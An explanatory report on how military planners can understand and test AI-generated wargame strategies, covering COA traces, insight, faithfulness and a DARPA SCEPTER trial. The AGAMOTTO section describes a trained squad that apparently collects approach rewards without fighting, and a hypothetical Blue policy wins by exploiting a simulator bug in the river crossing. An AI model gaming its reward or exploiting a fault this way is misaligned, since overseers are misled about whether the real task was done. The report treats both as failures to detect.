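# Explaining AI-Generated Wargame Strategies to Military and Strategy Experts: What Counts as an Insight and How Explanations Are Tested

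## Wargames, machine-made plans and the experts who must judge them

A wargame is a simulation of a conflict, played under set rules, in which the decisions of human or machine players shape the outcome. Armed forces use wargames to educate officers, try out equipment and test plans before troops carry them out. A program that plays the same simulated battle thousands of times may find a winning plan that no planner wrote. Subject-matter experts then have to judge whether the plan is good. These are people, such as planners and serving officers, who know the domain but not necessarily the AI. In research on board and video games, grandmasters and other strong players take the same role.

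Black and Darken (2024), of the US Naval Postgraduate School, collect several definitions of a wargame, and not all of them allow machine players. In the definition from the US military's Joint Publication 5-0, "people make decisions and respond to the consequences", so a game between two programs would not qualify. The wargame designer Peter Perla's definition refers only to "players representing the opposing sides", which can include programs.

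Wargames also serve different purposes. Goodman, Risi and Lucas (2020), in *AI and Wargaming*, a study for the UK Ministry of Defence, distinguish large games that test a whole planned force, repeated games that vary a single plan, games that explore a new concept or weapon, and tightly controlled games that compare items before a purchase. The main aim is seldom to win. War Room (2026), a US Army War College publication, quotes a reporter who watched officers there in 1914 and found them playing not "to see who will win, but to get results and experience". Black and Darken apply a similar standard to software. They consider a win by an AI only a first step towards giving planners useful insight, which they define as a change in what planners understand about the problem.

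### How a staff makes and compares plans

A course of action (COA) is a plan for reaching a military objective, laid out in phases or conditional on the situation. Park, Shim and Kim (2026), in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, a South Korean proposal for automating the work, describe four steps:

1. In mission analysis, the staff reads the order from higher headquarters and draws out the stated tasks, the implied tasks and the constraints.
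2. In COA development, it drafts several feasible plans.
3. In COA analysis, it wargames each draft against the enemy's most likely plan.
4. In COA selection, it compares the drafts on probability of success, expected losses and reliability, and recommends one.

In one example, a battalion must secure a hill and a road. Ridges across its path favour the defender, but the road runs in the direction of the advance and makes movement easier. Two enemy companies and a platoon hold the forward positions, with a weaker company behind them. One draft plan might send the battalion straight up the road, and another might send infantry over the ridges first. Officers responsible for intelligence, manoeuvre, artillery, protection and supply will each look for different flaws in both plans.

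A military staff has time to draft only a few plans. In *Generative AI Wargaming Promises to Accelerate Mission Analysis*, an article from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, technical lead Bob Chalmers says that a commander might ask for three plans, whereas an AI could work through thousands of variations. Software already speeds up wargames played by people. Small Wars Journal describes a November 2025 exercise in which two groups of 16 officer-students, working with AI, completed nine full turns between them in under three hours. Teams without AI completed at most two turns each.

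Machine-made plans are attractive because they are quick to produce and may contain ideas that people would miss. Black and Darken cite the economist Thomas Schelling's remark that nobody can list the things that would not occur to him. A program that has not been taught military conventions might try some of them, which is one motive for research such as SCEPTER, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. Unfamiliar plans are also hard for experts to judge, because their experience is with plans made by people.

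### How a program learns to fight

Many of these programs learn by reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. Black and Darken (2024) describe the training loop in *Scaling Intelligent Agents in Combat Simulations for Wargaming*. The program receives a *state*, a description of the current situation, and chooses an *action*. The simulator works out what happens and returns a new state and a *reward*, a number that is higher for better results. The program chooses using a learned rule called its *policy*, which gives each available action a probability in every state. Training adjusts those probabilities to increase the total reward.

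Later rewards usually count for less in that total. If r₀ is the reward now and r₁ the reward one step later, the quantity to maximise is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on, where γ is a number below 1. With γ at 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for a little over a third of its value, and one a thousand steps away counts for almost nothing. Designers therefore often add small rewards along the way.

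*AGAMOTTO* (Corbett, 2026) describes a prototype from the US Army Cyber Institute at West Point that has all these parts. A simulated squad of about ten soldiers is trained to destroy an enemy squad of similar size in a digital copy of a training village in California. The state consists of the squad's position and its objective's position. The squad earns 5 points for destroying the enemy squad and loses 5 if it is destroyed. Each enemy death adds 0.45, each friendly death subtracts 0.50, and each decision that brings the squad closer to the enemy adds 0.002. Each battle lasts at most 5,000 steps.

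After 3.8 hours of training on a single desktop computer, the rewards had levelled off at an average of 7.75 per battle, but the squad had killed nobody and lost nobody. Corbett thinks that training settled too early on a locally good behaviour. The squad may have learned to collect points for approaching, since 5,000 approaching decisions would earn 10 points, slightly more than the 9.5 for wiping out ten enemies. Four altered versions of the training also fell short of the mission, and only one, which left out the rewards for individual casualties, produced any enemy deaths. Corbett now proposes to start training from the squad leader's own plan, but this idea is still untested. The reward looked healthy and only the casualty figures revealed the failure, so experts who judge a machine's strategy by its score alone could miss a failure like this.

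A policy is a neural network, a large set of numerical weights that turns a state into probabilities for actions. Even a successful policy is not a plan in the staff's sense. A military order, as Park and colleagues outline it, contains the situation, the mission, the commander's intent, the main phases and the tasks of each unit. The network contains no such text, so to get anything resembling a plan, someone has to run it in the simulator and record what happens.

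### How strong the machine players are in 2026

In 2024 Black and Darken wrote that no AI agent had been shown to outperform humans generally at wargaming. That is no longer true of board wargames. In Stratego, a two-player game, each side hides the identity of its pieces. Projects costing millions of dollars had failed to match its best players. *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes Ataraxos, a program that far surpassed those players for a few thousand dollars. Ataraxos learned by playing against itself and searches ahead during the game. AtaraxosAI's *Ataraxos vs. Pim Niemeijer*, the developers' archive of a 20-game series against a four-time world champion, lists 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss for the program. Ataraxos played a fixed strategy, which gave Niemeijer the advantage of being able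 to look for weaknesses from game to game.

The method works in more than one game. In *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego*, Zewe (2026) reports that the system also outplayed top humans in other strategy games with different rules. In *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games*, Zhang and Sandholm (2026) reached superhuman play in Fog of War chess, a variant with hidden information.

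Professional combat simulators are a bigger problem. Goodman and colleagues estimated that a player of *Command*, a commercial air and naval wargame accurate enough for some defence work, makes about 100,000 decisions in one game, with more than ten billion possible actions to choose from. *Military service members to square off against AI in 'Mindgame' tournament* (Harper, 2026) describes a Marine Corps contest in *Command Professional Edition* between human players and an AI from the company Strategy Robot, scheduled from December 1, 2026 to April 1, 2027. After a game, participants can discuss their own strengths and weaknesses with a language model, but the announcement does not mention a comparable account of why the AI played as it did.

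Language models are easy to put into a wargame because they write out their moves and reasons in ordinary prose, but so far they are weaker players than specialised AI agents. Turn Zero's *Adapt the Doctrine, Not Just the Kit* (2026), an essay by a wargaming practitioner, rates them "decent (not perfect)" at playing the enemy. Defense.info's *Integration Over Numbers* (2026) reports that in a German project simulating fights between fleets of uncrewed vessels, their tactics usually lost to those of specialised agents. The AI players whose strategies most need explaining are therefore often those that don't give reasons in words.

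### What a battle record leaves out

Such a player produces a COA trace, the record of one simulated run with every action, observation and result in order. In an invented battle, Blue has six units and one hour to capture a bridge. Red defends it with one company and keeps another in reserve. Blue's policy gives every unit an order every five seconds, which makes 4,320 orders over the hour. Six of the entries might read as follows.

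| Time | Unit | Observation | Order | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 04:10 | Blue 2 | No enemy in sight | Move towards the northern ford | Advances 40 m |
| 11:35 | Blue 2 | Red drone overhead | Halt | Red artillery opens fire |
| 12:05 | Blue 2 | Shells landing nearby | Pull back behind the wood | One vehicle damaged |
| 19:40 | Blue 5 (drone team) | Red reserve driving north | Keep watching | Reserve stays in view |
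| 31:20 | Blue 1 | Four Red vehicles at the bridge | Fire | One Red vehicle destroyed |
| 44:55 | Blue 3 | No Red vehicles at the bridge | Cross | Blue holds the bridge |

Somebody had to pick these six lines out of 4,320, most of which record a vehicle moving another 40 metres. An officer who reads the six will probably see a feint in which Blue 2 shows itself in the north, the Red reserve goes after it, and the bridge is short of defenders when the attack comes. The lines fit less interesting explanations equally well. Blue 2 may have blundered towards the ford and fled. The Red reserve may have driven north because its script sent it there at minute 19. Blue might have taken the bridge even with the reserve in place.

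The trace shows the order of events but not what caused them. To find out whether the trip to the ford mattered, an analyst would have to remove it, keep everything else the same and replay the battle many times. If Blue's share of wins dropped from 80 per cent to 35, the trip helped. If it stayed at 80, the trip made no difference to Blue's chances of winning, and the feint was only the officer's interpretation.

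Fixed rules determine the last column in the invented battle, but not in open-ended wargames where a language model also acts as umpire. Matlin (2026) points out in *Position* that the model's language in these games determines both what a player attempts and what then counts as having happened. A trace from such a game is therefore partly a record of the model's rulings. Matlin argues that no wargame of this type should inform planning without a safety case that outsiders can audit.

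### What planners want explained

Park and colleagues say a commander should get, with each recommended COA, a justification of how the system arrived at each predicted outcome, the phases at which advantages or disadvantages appeared, and the parts of the operation that may need adjusting. For the bridge, the commander should get the moves in order, minute 19 marked as the moment the battle turned, the reason the reserve's departure made the crossing possible, and some idea of when the plan would fail. It would fail if a Red commander ignored the ford, and it might fail if fog kept the drone team from seeing the reserve.

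The Applied Physics Laboratory puts more weight on motives. Its team has connected language models to AFSIM, a simulation framework widely used in the military, and is building a function that interprets what each player, human or AI, was trying to achieve. The idea comes from the laboratory's work on an AI co-pilot, which has to model a human pilot's intentions. It does not transfer straightforwardly to AI players, because a policy trained on rewards may not have intentions as a pilot does. The statement "Blue 2 wanted to lure the reserve away" may reflect only weights that made turning back likely, but it can still be a useful summary if it predicts what the policy does next time.

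Chalmers calls explainability critical because it should give commanders "appropriate confidence" that an AI's suggestions rest on sound reasoning and assumptions. To do that, an explanation must lower confidence in a bad plan as readily as it raises confidence in a good one. Goodman and colleagues had judged explainability "desirable rather than essential" in 2020. The disagreement may reflect different uses. An analyst who compares two radars over thousands of runs can work largely from averages, but a commander carries out one plan, once, against an enemy who may not behave like the simulated one. Neither Park and colleagues nor the laboratory reports a test of which explanations help a commander, so their lists are informed guesses.

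### Explaining a move, a run or a policy

Planners' questions also differ in how much of the machine's behaviour they cover. The question "Why did Blue 2 pull back at 12:05 instead of pressing on?" covers one move. A good answer compares the actions open to the unit in that state, for instance by giving the reward the system predicted for each.

"How did Blue take the bridge?" is a question about one run. Answering it requires choosing a handful of events from thousands and showing how they connect, which correct explanations of all 4,320 individual orders would not do. The answer must also account for luck, since the same policy might have lost if the first Red shell had hit Blue 2 squarely.

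The question "What does this player do against an enemy with a reserve?" is about the whole policy, so a single trace cannot answer it. An analyst needs many runs with different terrain, forces and opponents before saying that the policy tends to draw a reserve away before crossing, and does so only while the drone team can see the reserve leave. Such a statement lets a planner foresee failure, though it can be true in general and still be wrong about a particular battle.

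A course of action (COA) can take two forms, which need different explanations. A plan laid out in phases resembles the account of a single run, and a staff that copies it also relies on that run's chance events turning out the same way. A plan conditional on the situation ("cross once the reserve has gone north; otherwise wait") is closer to a summary of the policy, and a staff can trust it only in situations that the runs behind it covered.

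## What counts as an insight, and how understanding can be tested

An explanation of an AI-generated plan should help an expert understand something new. Wargaming theorists, psychologists and planning staffs can mean different things by "understanding something new", and the differences matter most when an AI wins by a method that would fail outside the simulator.

Suppose that Blue finds another way to win the battle for the bridge. The river is 30 metres wide and too deep for vehicles, yet Blue 3 drives across it downstream and attacks Red's company from behind. Blue wins nine battles in ten this way. The cause is a programming error. A vehicle covers 40 metres between orders, and the simulator checks the water's depth only at the start and end of each move, so a vehicle that starts on one bank and stops on the other crosses as if on dry land.

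### Three accounts of insight

In wargaming theory, insight comes from the players' decisions. Ellison and Shepherd (2025), in *Might wargaming be another instance where “Anything you can do, AI can do better”?*, describe a wargame as a thought experiment. Each player builds a mental model, a working idea of what is happening and what each choice would lead to, and uses it to decide. The decisions give an observer clues about those models. Ellison and Shepherd therefore judge an insight less by whether the decision succeeded than by whether it faithfully reflects the player's model. They argue that many decisions are tentative guesses, and that a good decision can lose when dice settle part of the outcome.

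By this standard, Blue's nine wins in ten matter little. Ellison and Shepherd's definition of a wargame, adapted from a 2008 version of Perla's, covers only decisions by human players, so it excludes the policy's crossing. Even if a human officer had ordered the crossing, the order alone wouldn't show why. The officer might have believed that the water was shallow there, or might have known about the error and exploited it, which would be playing to "beat the rules". Ellison and Shepherd concede that players can reach identical decisions from quite different models, and they call for better ways of finding out which model a player used. An analyst might learn more from Red's commander, who left the bank unguarded, believing that nobody could cross.

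The psychologist Gary Klein, in *Seeing What Others Don't* (2013), starts from the person who has the insight. Most laboratory studies give students artificial puzzles, so Klein collected 120 cases from natural settings. His working definition of an insight is "an unexpected shift to a better story". People in his cases reached insights by noticing a contradiction, making a connection, or dropping a bad assumption when they were desperate. Insights typically come suddenly, with excitement, ideas that fit tightly together and confidence in the new direction. The better story also has to be truer, and Farnam Street, a website about thinking and decisions, quotes Klein's description of the new beliefs as "more accurate, more comprehensive".

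An officer who watches Blue 3 cross the river may wrongly conclude that rivers no longer protect a flank. Even if the officer shows every one of Klein's signs, this isn't an insight, because the new story is worse than the old one. A colleague watching the same COA trace notices that Blue 3 has no bridging equipment, thinks "that can't be right" and finds the programming error. The colleague has gained an insight about the simulator.

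A planning staff may prefer a more practical standard, by which an insight has to change a plan. In one of Klein's cases, British carrier aircraft attacked Italian battleships in the harbour of Taranto in November 1940. The Japanese admiral Isoroku Yamamoto and the American admiral Harold Stark both realised that the US fleet at Pearl Harbor was vulnerable to the same kind of attack. Yamamoto turned his insight into a battle plan, but the Americans did not act on Stark's warning. Klein credits both men with the insight, whereas the practical standard would credit only Yamamoto.

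The practical standard can wrongly count the river crossing as an insight. A staff that learns of the crossing may move a platoon from the bridge to guard the bank, which changes its plan even though the threat exists only in the software. To exclude this case, the standard would have to require a better plan, not just a different one. The standard also excludes an officer who learns why a plan works and rightly keeps it unchanged. Black and Darken's definition of insight, a change in what planners understand, includes that officer.

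### Novelty, truth, comprehension and usefulness

These accounts emphasize different properties of an idea. It can be new to the expert, true of real battles, clear to the person who holds it, or useful for a plan. As some invented cases show, an idea can have any one of these properties without the other three.

| Property | An idea that has only this property |
|---|---|
| Novelty | Blue 3's drive across the river surprises everybody. It would fail in a real river, nobody can yet say why it worked, and no plan can use it. |
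| Truth | The staff has always known that the northern ford floods in April. Nobody knows why, and the attack is in August. |
| Comprehension | An officer can explain every step of the familiar argument that smoke will hide the crossing. Red's thermal sights see through the smoke, so a plan built on the argument would fail. |
| Usefulness | A staff always keeps one company back because it expects an attack from the south. The attack never comes, but the spare company keeps proving handy for reasons that nobody has worked out. |

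Researchers can check novelty by asking experts whether they have seen the idea before, and usefulness, at least inside the simulator, by replaying the plan. Truth is harder to establish because the battle often happens only in the simulator. Comprehension is also hard to test, because researchers can't observe it directly and have to infer it from what people say, predict or do.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

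An expert can understand an explanation and still misunderstand the AI system, because the explanation may be wrong. An explanation can be plausible, meaning that it sounds right, without being faithful. *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI* (Mansi, Kim and Riedl, 2026) describes faithfulness as the extent to which an explanation corresponds to the variables that affected the system's output.

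It is plausible that Blue 2 turned back from the ford in the original battle to lure the Red reserve away. An analyst could test whether this explanation is also faithful by deleting the reserve from the policy's input and replaying the moment. If Blue 2 still turns back, the reserve played no part in the choice. Replaying the battle without the trip to the ford shows only whether the trip helped, and it might have helped even if the policy turned Blue 2 back only because of the shells.

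A plausible explanation of the river crossing would be that Blue surprised Red on an unguarded flank. A faithful explanation would have to mention that vehicles cross deep water without slowing down, which would lead most officers to suspect a fault in the simulator.

### Ratings and the illusion of explanatory depth

The easiest way to test an explanation is to ask people what they think of it. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018), by Robert Hoffman, Shane Mueller, Gary Klein and Jordan Litman, provides a scale on which users rate how far they agree that an explanation is satisfying, detailed enough, complete and useful for their goals. The paper separates this satisfaction score from the quality of the explanation, which a judge can assess with a checklist, and from the user's understanding of the system, which needs its own test. It also discusses measures of curiosity, trust and the joint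 performance of person and machine.

A person can give high ratings without having understood anything. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), 128 people rated charts about AI systems with and without an explanation written by a language model. The explanations raised self-rated understanding by about 0.35 points and self-rated trust by about 0.26. A fluent but false explanation might have done the same. *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2021) warns that more explanatory material may simply make a system feel more trustworthy, without improving understanding or performance.

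People overrate their understanding of many things besides AI. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this error the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* sets out their procedure:

1. Participants learned to use a 7-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
2. They rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as a zip or a can opener.
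3. For four of the items, they wrote a step-by-step causal explanation.
4. They answered a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, and then read an expert's explanation.
5. They rated their understanding again.

People rated their understanding lower after they had tried to explain. They overestimated their understanding of causal mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. Later researchers found the illusion in experts as well as novices, so an officer's experience may not protect much against it.

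One cause is that people who can name a thing's parts tend to assume they know how it works. An officer who can list Blue's six units and their tasks may likewise assume they understand the plan. People also confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing its mechanism, as *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out. Contrary evidence does not always correct these mistakes. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a literature review for DARPA's explainable-AI programme, describes "knowledge shields", arguments that learners use to protect an oversimplified view.

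Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for the illusion in people who read explanations of an AI system. Their participants played private lenders, and the system predicted the risk that each borrower would miss a payment. It used seven facts about the borrower. The explanation started from the average default rate of 32 per cent and showed how many percentage points each fact added or took away:

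predicted risk = 32% + contribution of fact 1 + … + contribution of fact 7

For one borrower, having three or more dependants lowered the prediction by 7 points. Contributions like this one are Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide a joint result among the factors that produced it. Participants could compare 16 borrowers at a time, view new ones and try out invented ones.

The researchers ran the study first with 40 people supervised by a moderator and then online with 107 people without supervision. Participants rated their understanding from 1 to 7 at each stage.

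| Stage | Mean rating, online | Mean rating, supervised |
|---|---|---|
| After studying predictions without explanations | 4.33 | stage left out |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.75 | 4.60 |
| After writing down how the system works | 4.61 | 3.95 |
| After predicting the system's outputs | 4.63 | 4.10 |
| After seeing their own test results | 3.64 | 3.73 |

The test had eight questions. Six asked which of five ranges a borrower's predicted risk fell in, and two asked which of three borrowers had the highest or lowest risk. Guessing would give an average of 6 × 1/5 + 2 × 1/3, or just under 1.9 correct answers. The online group averaged 2.66 and the supervised group 2.85. Taking the test did not lower people's ratings in either group, but seeing their results did. In the online group, the average rating then fell below its level before anyone had seen an explanation.

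The participants were lay people judging loans. They had all seen the explanations before the test, so the experiment cannot show whether the explanations improved their predictions, but it does show that people can do badly on a test of understanding without noticing. A study that stopped after the explanations would have reported only a gain from 4.33 to 4.75.

People can also rate their own understanding too low. In *Better Together?* (2024), most participants gave their understanding the same rating before and after they saw explanations, but said in interviews that it had improved. They had learned from the explanations how much there was to know, and had raised their standard for a good understanding. Earlier studies cited in the paper found that dense explanations improved people's understanding, as measured by tests, but lowered their own ratings of it.

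### Predicting what the system will do

Task prediction is harder to pass on confidence alone. A person sees a situation and says what the system will do next, and the answer is correct if it matches the system's choice, even when that choice is bad. In *CoAX*, Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) write f(x) for the system's output in situation x, and h(x, e) for the person's prediction after seeing x and an explanation e. In their notation, good understanding means that h(x, e) is close to f(x). Researchers can measure the benefit of an explanation by subtracting people's accuracy without it from their accuracy with it.

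*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) used this measure with 28 people. Each participant saw a yes-or-no question and the answer from GPT-4, an older language model, then predicted how GPT-4 would answer an altered version of the question. When participants also saw GPT-4's explanation, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a 5-point scale. Their accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent, while random guessing would score 50 per cent.

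The explanations helped most when they stated a rule that also applied to the new question. Others were persuasive but irrelevant. One participant read a comparison between mail carriers and more dangerous jobs, and took it to mean that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth use this example to illustrate how a convincing detail can turn a correct prediction into a wrong one. The sample is small and the two-point gain may be noise, but confidence clearly rose much more than accuracy.

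Some people predict well by using shortcuts. Rawshan and colleagues asked 20 students to think aloud while they predicted an AI system's outputs, such as whether it would put a wine in the high-quality or low-quality group. Some students saw bars showing how strongly each of five measurements pushed towards one group or the other, and all of them learned to add the bars up. This gives the right answer without any idea of why alcohol or acidity should matter. Other students saw only how important each measurement was, not its direction, and some of them ignored the wine's values and matched patterns in the importance scores.

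Another shortcut is to predict that nothing will change. When Hong and Roth changed only a word such as "all" to "some", participants predicted 82 per cent of the answers correctly before they had seen any explanation. This shortcut is even easier in a wargame. Most of Blue's 4,320 orders are for a vehicle to keep driving, so an officer who always predicted "keep driving" would score very well. A fair test would ask the officer to predict the policy's orders at the few moments when they change, such as Blue 2's retreat, without showing the explanation of that moment.

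### Finding the system's faults

Someone who can predict a system's ordinary behaviour may still miss when it goes wrong. To test for this, researchers plant a fault or choose known errors, then ask participants which outputs are wrong or what the system cannot do. The score has to account for false alarms, because someone who rejects every output will catch every fault.

*The Illusion of Competence* (2024) reports a test of this kind with a system that answers questions about pictures. The researchers manipulated the system's input and checked whether its written explanations let people diagnose its limitations. Even in this simple case, participants struggled to form an accurate idea of the system. Rawshan and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which explanations made it harder for people to detect a model's mistakes. People may miss a mistake because the explanation makes it look deliberate.

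An expert can pass a test of understanding with domain knowledge alone. Any officer who knows how deep the river is will object to Blue 3's crossing. The objection is valuable to the staff, but the officer could make it without understanding the policy. Asking where else Blue would attempt such a crossing would reveal more. An officer who answers "at any river less than 40 metres wide" has understood the policy's fault.

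People seem to want outside information for checks like this. Mansi and colleagues interviewed nine doctors and five teachers about imaginary AI recommendations for drug doses and school courses. Participants most often mentioned cross-references to sources they already trusted, such as medical guidelines and teaching standards. For the river, a depth chart next to the trace might help more than a longer account of Blue's tactics.

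### New problems and repaired plans

In a transfer test, people study the explanations and then solve new problems without them. Researchers compare scores before and after the study period, preferably with a second group that practises for equally long without explanations, since practice alone can raise scores. Chess grandmasters have taken a test of this type. A transfer test gives stronger evidence of understanding than task prediction because participants have to make good decisions themselves, which takes more than predicting the machine's decisions.

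Memory can still stand in for understanding. Rawshan and colleagues built a model of how people predict an AI system's answers from remembered examples. Each example gets a weight of

e^(−αd) × t^(−λ)

where d measures how different the example is from the new case, t is the time since the person saw it, and α and λ set how quickly the weight falls with difference and with time. The answer with the largest total weight is the most likely prediction. With α at 1 and λ at 0.5, an example at distance 0.5 from four minutes ago has a weight of about 0.61 × 0.5, or 0.30. A less similar example at distance 1 from one minute ago has a weight of 0.37. If the two point to different answers, the recent one wins with a probability of 55 per cent.

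The formula contains nothing about causes, but models that combined it with additions for each reasoning strategy fitted people's predictions better than standard machine-learning substitutes did. An officer might likewise solve a new problem because it resembles the bridge problem. Good transfer problems should therefore look different but need the same idea, such as a harbour where a feint draws away patrol boats. They should also include a bridge where a feint fails because the Red reserve has orders to stay put.

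A poor score on the day of a study doesn't prove that an explanation was useless. Klein's list of ways to prevent insight during a study includes fixing the time in advance, allowing no more than an hour, giving people an unfamiliar task and making them think aloud. Experience mattered in two-thirds of his cases. These are good reasons to test real planners on problems from their own work, and to test them again some weeks later.

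Plan repair is the test closest to what a military staff does. The officers write a plan, the machine finds a weakness in it, and the officers change the plan so it no longer fails that way. Researchers can replay the old and new plans against the same opponent and compare how often each succeeds. In one military trial, planners had to repair their own plan this way.

Plan repair is a demanding criterion because explanations often change what people think without changing what they do. From their 14 interviews, Mansi and colleagues catalogued 60 kinds of action that people would take in response to 12 kinds of information. Participants mentioned about 2,190 mental actions, such as comparing options or adjusting expectations, but only 270 actions in the outside world and 200 within the AI system. One doctor expected the information to increase their trust in the system and added, "I know that's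 not an active verb." Participants were describing what they would do with a mock-up screen, which is weak evidence of what they would do at work. Testing for plan repair means observing whether people change the plan, rather than asking what they intend to do.

Officers can repair a plan without understanding its weakness. They may add troops everywhere, copy the machine's remedy or try changes at random until one wins. Researchers can make this harder by fixing the size of the force, limiting the number of attempts and asking for a written prediction before each replay. These measures would not catch the staff that moved a platoon to the riverbank. Its new plan stops Blue 3 every time in the simulator, which wrongly lets vehicles cross the river. Only a replay in a second simulator without that error would show that the platoon is guarding a river no vehicle can cross.

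## A trial in which planners had to repair their own plan

In a trial by researchers at Charles River Analytics, a US company with military customers, a system searched a simulated war for ways a weaker side could beat a stronger one. Experts then had to fix the stronger side's plan. Harradon, Golan and colleagues presented the work in *AI-Driven Course of Action Generation Using Neuro-symbolic Methods* (2024) at I/ITSEC, a training and simulation conference.

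### DARPA's search for surprising plans

Charles River holds contracts under DARPA's Strategic Chaos Engine for Planning, Tactics, Experimentation and Resiliency (SCEPTER) programme. On its programme page, *SCEPTER*, DARPA asks for software agents that discover "novel, relevant, and interpretable COAs" (courses of action). The agents pursue a goal without a script, so they may try things that no planner would have scripted.

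SCEPTER's simulations run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than real time, with up to 10,000 agents. Even at the lower speed, a day of computing yields about 10,000 day-long battles. No staff could read them all, so DARPA also wants measures of quality for selecting a small number of plans for people to check.

Developers get this speed by simplifying the simulation, for instance by letting units affect only their neighbours. Simplification can create false opportunities, like the river that vehicles cross as if it were dry land. As a safeguard, the programme reruns a few of the best plans in detailed simulators that the military already trusts, and people then review them.

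The company received $4 million for SCEPTER's first phase and $9.9 million for the second. Michael Harradon, who leads the project and is the paper's first author, says the first phase cut training time by a factor of 1,000, extended games to more than a day and produced "human-understandable plans". Charles River Analytics' *PERCIVAL-MERLIN* describes a separate project for the Office of Naval Research in which the company also used the paper's central method, so the method alone is not enough to tell which contract paid for the trial.

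Later trials may never become public. Keller (2022), in *DARPA SCEPTER project seeks to develop battle planning for complex military engagements*, reported that DARPA would classify the second phase. DARPA's *DISCORD* (2026) describes a newer programme, open for proposals from May to July 2026, that aims to give commanders a varied set of strategies instead of a single best one. Commanders and operators should be able to validate what it produces, according to Intelligence Community News' *DARPA releases DISCORD solicitation*.

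### Programs with gaps for a network to fill

Harradon and colleagues use *neural program policies*, in which experts write the skeleton of a program in a small, purpose-built programming language and a neural network fills in the choices the experts leave open. An ordinary policy is entirely a neural network, and nothing inside it has a name that an officer would recognise.

Four keywords connect the program to the network. OBSERVE passes information to the network, ACT asks it for a choice, REWARD gives it a score, and DONE marks the end of the task. In the battle for the bridge, a much simplified skeleton for Red might look like this:

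```
DEFEND THE BRIDGE (Red)
repeat
    OBSERVE   Blue units in sight, Red losses, minutes left
    ACT       hold the bridge, raid the fuel trucks, or withdraw
    carry out the choice for two minutes
    REWARD    1 point for each Blue vehicle stopped
until DONE    the hour is over, or one side has no vehicles left
```

Training changes only how the network chooses among the three options, not the experts' instructions for carrying out a raid. An officer can read the skeleton before training and object, for example, that Red earns points for stopping vehicles but none for keeping the bridge. The squad that Corbett trained may have collected points for approaching the enemy instead of fighting, and a readable reward line gives people a chance to notice such a problem in advance.

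The skeleton also limits what the machine can discover. This Red can never blow up the bridge, because nobody wrote that option. It can still surprise its designers by combining familiar options in an order or at a moment they had not considered. Schelling's remark that nobody can list the things that would not occur to him also applies to the people who write the skeleton. A looser skeleton leaves more room for novelty but makes the resulting behaviour harder to interpret.

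Harradon and colleagues first tried their method on control problems from OpenAI Gym, a standard collection of small tasks for comparing learning methods. They then moved to StarCraft II, a real-time computer game in which players gather resources, build bases and command armies. Battles in the game usually take place on land and in the air, so the researchers added sea and undersea forces and new support functions.

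### How much smaller the search becomes

The benefit of a skeleton shows up in the number of possible action sequences, W. If a player has |A₁| options at the first step, |A₂| at the second and so on, W is the product of all these numbers. The product soon becomes too large to handle, so it is easier to work with its logarithm, which turns multiplication into addition:

log W = log|A₁| + log|A₂| + … = Σ log|Aᵢ|

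A game with 10,000 steps and 100,000 options at each step has a sum of 10,000 × ln(100,000), or about 115,000. A 50-fold cut leaves about 2,300. A skeleton with 1,000 decisions and ten options at each would achieve that cut, since 1,000 × ln(10) is about 2,300. Having fewer decisions reduces the sum by a factor of ten, and having fewer options reduces it by a further factor of five.

The factor-of-50 cut applies to the logarithm of the number of sequences, so the number itself falls from 10^50,000 to 10^1,000. That is still too many to work through one by one. Even the short program for the bridge, with 30 choices among three options, allows about 200 trillion sequences. The network still has to learn which sequences are worth trying, but far fewer of its attempts consist of vehicles driving back and forth.

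Harradon and colleagues also speed up the search with a *surrogate model*, a simpler substitute for the full simulation. The surrogate runs about 10,000 times faster than real time, so each attempt takes less time, while the skeleton reduces the number of things to try.

### From thousands of orders to a timeline

A COA trace is easier to read when it lists fewer decisions. Harradon and colleagues built a viewer that shows the program, a timeline of the run and an animated map. Programmers use the marker @trace to tag the parts of the program they want recorded. If Red's two-minute raid is tagged, the timeline can show it as a single entry, such as "minute 21: raid the fuel trucks". At one order every five seconds, each vehicle would receive 24 orders during the same raid.

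With the three displays side by side, an officer can see on the map that Red's reserve has turned north, check the timeline for what it did beforehand, and check the program for the other options it had at that moment. The original six-line bridge trace did not list alternatives.

The program faithfully shows how the parts the experts wrote work, because the computer carries out those instructions. It does not show why the network started the raid at minute 21 instead of minute 15. That timing comes from numerical weights, as in any other policy, so an officer has to infer the reason from what was happening at the time.

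The names in the program can also mislead. An expert may call an option "raid the fuel trucks" because it sends vehicles towards them, but the network may have learned to use it because the route also leads away from Blue's artillery. The timeline would then show a raid whenever Red was actually escaping. Someone would have to move the trucks and replay the battle to find out which description fits.

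### The trial and its repair criterion

In the trial, a weaker Red faced a stronger Blue in the extended version of StarCraft II. The system produced several thousand traces, and Red won in only a few of them. Those wins are informative because a Blue plan that loses despite the larger force may have a weakness that more troops would not necessarily fix.

Clustering, which groups items by similarity, reduced the material to about five groups. It requires a measure of how much two traces differ. A simple measure is the number of changes needed to turn one list of events into another. "Withdraw, wait, raid, hold" becomes "withdraw, raid, hold" with a single deletion, so those two runs probably belong together. Turning the first list into "lay mines, retreat, counter-attack" takes three replacements and a deletion, which suggests a different strategy.

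Experts can then study a few runs from each group instead of thousands of near-copies. But the groups depend on the measure used to compare runs. If it compares routes on the map, it may separate two runs that use the same trick in different places. A measure that compares only the order of events may group a raid that succeeds by surprise with one that succeeds because Blue has run out of ammunition.

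Three of the roughly five clusters met all of the trial's criteria. A cluster met the explainability criterion only if experts could find the winning traces, follow the sequence of events and understand why it worked. An insight ranked high only if it let them fix the Blue plan. This requirement is stricter than Black and Darken's definition of insight.

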